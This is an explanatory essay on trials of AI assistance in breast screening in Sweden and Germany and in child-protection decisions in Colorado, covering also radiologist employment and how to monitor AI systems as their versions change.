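Breast screening has the fullest evidence of this kind. In Sweden, as in much of Europe, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or reading with an AI system. A computer assigned the women after their images had been taken. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's images to read.

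The system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each that scored 10, about 7% of the total. Radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they could also turn on marks showing suspicious spots, but only after reading the images without them. They had instructions to recall women in the top 1% of risk for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

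The detection figures come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results in January 2026. These covered *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years.

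| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Interval cancers matter more than the detection count, because they tend to be aggressive and include those that screening missed. Both Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* and Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) reported 12% fewer interval cancers with AI. The difference was 11 cases, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). The trial was designed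 to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more.

The share of cancers found, in the last row, also needs careful interpretation. Random assignment made the groups alike, so about the same number of women in each should have had cancer. Yet by the end of the follow-up, doctors had diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared later, so most of the extra ones would not have surfaced within two years. Some would have been found at the next screening, so the AI brought those diagnoses forward. Others might never have caused harm, and those women would have been treated unnecessarily.

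Hernström and colleagues give some reason to think most of the extra detection was useful. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, and none of the extra non-invasive ones were the lowest grade. But 33 of the 53 were grade I, the slowest-growing invasive kind. The next round of screening should help to settle this, because the AI group should have fewer cancers left to find if the AI only brought diagnoses forward. Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, says in Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* that her team plans to study that round.

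### Where the Swedish gain came from

The arrangement saved work by letting the system decide whether a second radiologist would look at a woman's images, but the system never decided that she was healthy. The extra cancers must have been found mainly because the system assisted the radiologists, since removing a reader should not raise detection. The trial's first report, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues), cites a meta-analysis in which two readers found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than one.

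The assistance here combined the risk score, the marks and the instruction about the top 1%. Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the score hoping to make them more suspicious of high-risk images and less suspicious of the rest. Separating the effects of these parts would require more trial groups, such as one in which two radiologists read every image with the AI's help and one in which the system chose the number of readers but showed them nothing.

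The trial had no group in which the system decided alone, but the first report, on the women enrolled up to July 2022, allows rough estimates for the highest and lowest scores. Among the 490 examinations in the top 1%, radiologists recalled 189 women, of whom 136 had cancer. If the system had recalled all 490, the group's 861 recalls would have risen by about a third. Radiologists found six cancers in the 30,464 examinations that scored between 1 and 7. Clearing those examinations automatically would have removed roughly two-thirds of the remaining readings and missed six of the 244 cancers found. Neither estimate includes cancers that the radiologists dismissed or overlooked.

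During the trial, the system did not analyse the control group's images, so nobody knew how it would have assessed images that radiologists read without it. Lång told Allegretto that her team is now running the same software on those images. Because the interval cancers are also known, this will give a much better estimate of how well the system performs alone, though some cancers that only the system flags will still have no diagnosis.

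The results also come from one reading centre with 16 mostly experienced radiologists, one make of mammography machine and a recall rate that is low by international standards.

### Breast screening in Germany

PRAIM, a German study, is more than four times as large but was not randomised. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each examination, and each chose, image by image, whether to use a viewer with AI. The AI group consisted of the women for whom at least one radiologist used it.

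The AI tagged 57% of examinations as normal and triggered a "safety net" in about 1.5%. The safety net appeared only after the radiologist had called the images unsuspicious, then showed her the suspicious region and prompted her to reconsider.

Letting radiologists choose which viewer to use could have biased the comparison. Some used the AI viewer to read the examinations tagged normal and then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer lacked some features they wanted for difficult images. The control group therefore contained more of the suspicious cases. The researchers learned of this from user feedback while collecting data and had to change their analysis. They gave the most weight to comparisons in which the same pair of readers was about equally likely to use either viewer, and adjusted for the normal tag.

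| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers, as counted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, as counted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment more than doubles the gain in cancers detected and turns a clear rise in recalls into a slight fall, presumably because pairs of readers who recall many women even without the AI used it more. Eisemann and colleagues ran several checks, including a simulated placebo that correctly showed almost no effect. But the method assumes that, for a given pair of readers, only the tag influenced the choice of viewer. Among examinations not tagged normal, 3.7% in the AI group and 3.3% in the control group passed the safety net's threshold, so the AI group may still have had slightly more obvious cancers. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the system.

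PRAIM shows more clearly than MASAI what assistance contributed, because the software recorded the radiologist's verdict before and after each alert. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. That is 0.8 per 1,000 women, most of the adjusted gain of 1.0, though the second reader would have caught some of these cancers anyway. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the 1,156 rejected alerts. More than half of the adjusted gain consisted of non-invasive cancers, so unnecessary treatment is a greater concern than in MASAI. PRAIM has not yet reported interval cancers.

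Results in use can also help estimate the effects of delegation. If the system had cleared every examination it tagged normal, readings would have fallen by 57% and recalls would have been 15% lower than without AI. The adjusted detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, compared with 17.6% higher when radiologists read everything. In the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose images were tagged normal, and 20 of them (one in 95) had cancer.

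A real trial could come out differently, because radiologists who saw only the remaining images would know that cancer was more common among them and might recall more women. The system also did not classify about 42% of examinations, so PRAIM cannot show how well it would do alone on the difficult ones. The two studies are strong evidence for letting AI remove a second reading, but weaker evidence for letting it remove the first.

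### A child-protection score that helped unexpectedly

One of the best field trials outside medicine concerns calls reporting possible child abuse or neglect. For *Better Together?* (2025, revised February 2026), Grimon and Mills worked with a Colorado county where teams of about five social workers meet each morning and decide within minutes which reported families to investigate. They can visit about 30% of the families. An algorithm scored each child from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal to foster care within two years, mainly using the family's past contact with the agency. It did not use the new allegation, which the team had just heard read aloud.

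The trial randomised 4,681 children by household for 17 months. The team could see the score for half the households, and for the other half the score was left off the same screen. Children were reported 2.2 times on average, so each family stayed in its group when someone reported it again. Otherwise many control families would have ended up in the group with the score, and later outcomes could not have been attributed to having the score or not having it.

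Grimon and Mills also measured outcomes independently of the machine, by linking the children to statewide hospital records, which its developers had not used. Where teams could see the score, injury admissions were 21% lower, and an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046).

The overall rate of investigation stayed the same, but teams investigated more of the children who were coming to harm and fewer of those in better health. They did not investigate more high-scoring children, so that does not explain the benefit. Judging by their notes, the teams also talked more about family structure and recent changes in circumstances, which the score did not capture. Grimon and Mills suggest that, with the score, workers spent less effort piecing together the family's history and had more time to consider the new allegation.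 A researcher who judged the teams by how often they agreed with the algorithm would have missed the benefit.

For legal and practical reasons, the trial could not include a group in which the algorithm decided alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated its results from records. They concluded that teams with the score probably did better than the algorithm alone would have done, or than teams required to investigate every high-scoring child. Those estimates are less reliable than the randomised result, which is only just statistically significant. The six components of the index were chosen in advance, but the method of combining them was not. The same workers discussed both groups of families, so some of what they learned may have helped the control group.

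A second trial, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), randomised 4,752 referrals in Northampton County and produced the more familiar pattern. When supervisors saw a risk score, they placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Some of the fall may have occurred because children in foster care had left the homes that people were reporting. Similar tools evidently help in different ways, so an agency cannot assume it knows how its own will work.

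### What happens to the demand for experts

Trials of this kind measure the quality of decisions, not whether an organisation will need fewer experts. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten.

The opposite happened to employment. According to Deena Mousa's 2025 article in the magazine *Works in Progress*, US radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 training places that year, and radiologists earned about $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by more than a third over that decade, so the real increase in pay was closer to a tenth. The Mayo Clinic told *The New York Times* in 2025 that its radiology staff had grown by 55% since Hinton's prediction. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly,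 had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

One explanation is that doctors order more scans when reading them becomes quicker and cheaper. Another is that reading is only part of the job. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on tasks such as talking to other doctors and supervising scans. If AI halved the reading time, each scan would take 18% less of a radiologist's time, and a 22% rise in the number of scans would use up the saving, provided the other work grew in proportion. A third explanation is liability, since hospitals and their insurers want a doctor to be responsible for the report.

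Nobody has separated these explanations, and the systems hospitals bought in those years mostly looked for one disease at a time. We also can't tell from the growth in staff how many radiologists there would have been without AI. In the MASAI trial, AI removed 44% of the readings in a programme where a second reader had been standard, which suggests that the need for radiologists could change.

The evidence on younger workers is less reassuring. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, tracks US employment in payroll records. Its August 2026 update finds no widespread displacement, but it puts employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI 19% below that of their peers. The first version, a year earlier, put the gap at 13%. It found no such fall among older workers in the same occupations, and found the losses mainly where people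 use AI to automate tasks. The apprenticeship models would predict this if firms were handing beginners' routine work to machines.

Another possible explanation is remote work. The most exposed jobs are largely desk jobs that people can do from home, and teams that rarely meet find it harder to train beginners, so employers may prefer experienced workers. Remote work spread in 2020, more than two years before the gap opened, but firms could have taken that long to change whom they hired. The 2025 version of the study reported that the pattern was not confined to jobs suited to remote work, which is evidence against remote work being the only cause, though it could still be a partial one. A better test would compare equally exposed jobs at firms that did and did not bring staff back to the office.

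Unlike a 22-year-old in customer support, experienced radiologists have licences, long training and many tasks that AI does not do. A hospital should therefore not assume from the demand for its senior staff that its trainees' jobs are safe.

### When to repeat the test

MASAI used version 1.7 of its AI system. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared it with version 2.1 on past examinations. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, against 87.1% for the older one, so under MASAI's rules about half as many of these cancers would go to a single reader. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers, so the upgrade makes single reading safer but does not flag more of the cancers that screening misses.

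PRAIM's models changed three times during the study. Lång and colleagues keep the images from their trial so that they can run later versions of the software on them, and they say that hospitals need to monitor the software once it is in use. Running a new version on old images cannot show how radiologists respond to it. The fact-checking estimates with GPT-5.6 Sol suggested that an arrangement in which AI is a useful adviser can become a loss when the model improves.

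The people using the system change too. In MASAI's first report, AI-supported screening found 20% more cancers. Subtracting that report's counts from the final ones shows that, among the last 26,000 or so women, screening found 94 cancers with AI support and 59 without, over 50% more. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists were learning to use the system. The difference between the two periods could still be chance, but a department that judged the arrangement only in its first year might have settled on the wrong figure.

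The radiology department could therefore decide in advance which results would make it change course.

| Measurement | Result that calls for a change | Change |
|---|---|---|
| System's silent answers, scored by outcome at each probability | System alone does better than radiologists who see its answer | Let the system decide those images |
| Cases where the radiologist overruled the system | She was wrong in more than half | Limit overruling to the kinds of image where it helps |
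| Random checks of automated images | More missed nodules than the agreed limit | Return those images to radiologists |
| Unaided readings | Scores fall below those from before the system arrived | Add unaided practice with known outcomes |
| Old images run through a new version | More errors than before on any kind of image | Keep the old version for those images |

A department that checks such figures often will also see false alarms. If it tests one figure every month at the usual 5% significance level, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing has changed. It can set a stricter level for the monthly tests, or confirm a bad month on a fresh sample before it moves any cases. After a cluster of missed cancers, however, it should send the images back to radiologists first and then collect the fresh sample.
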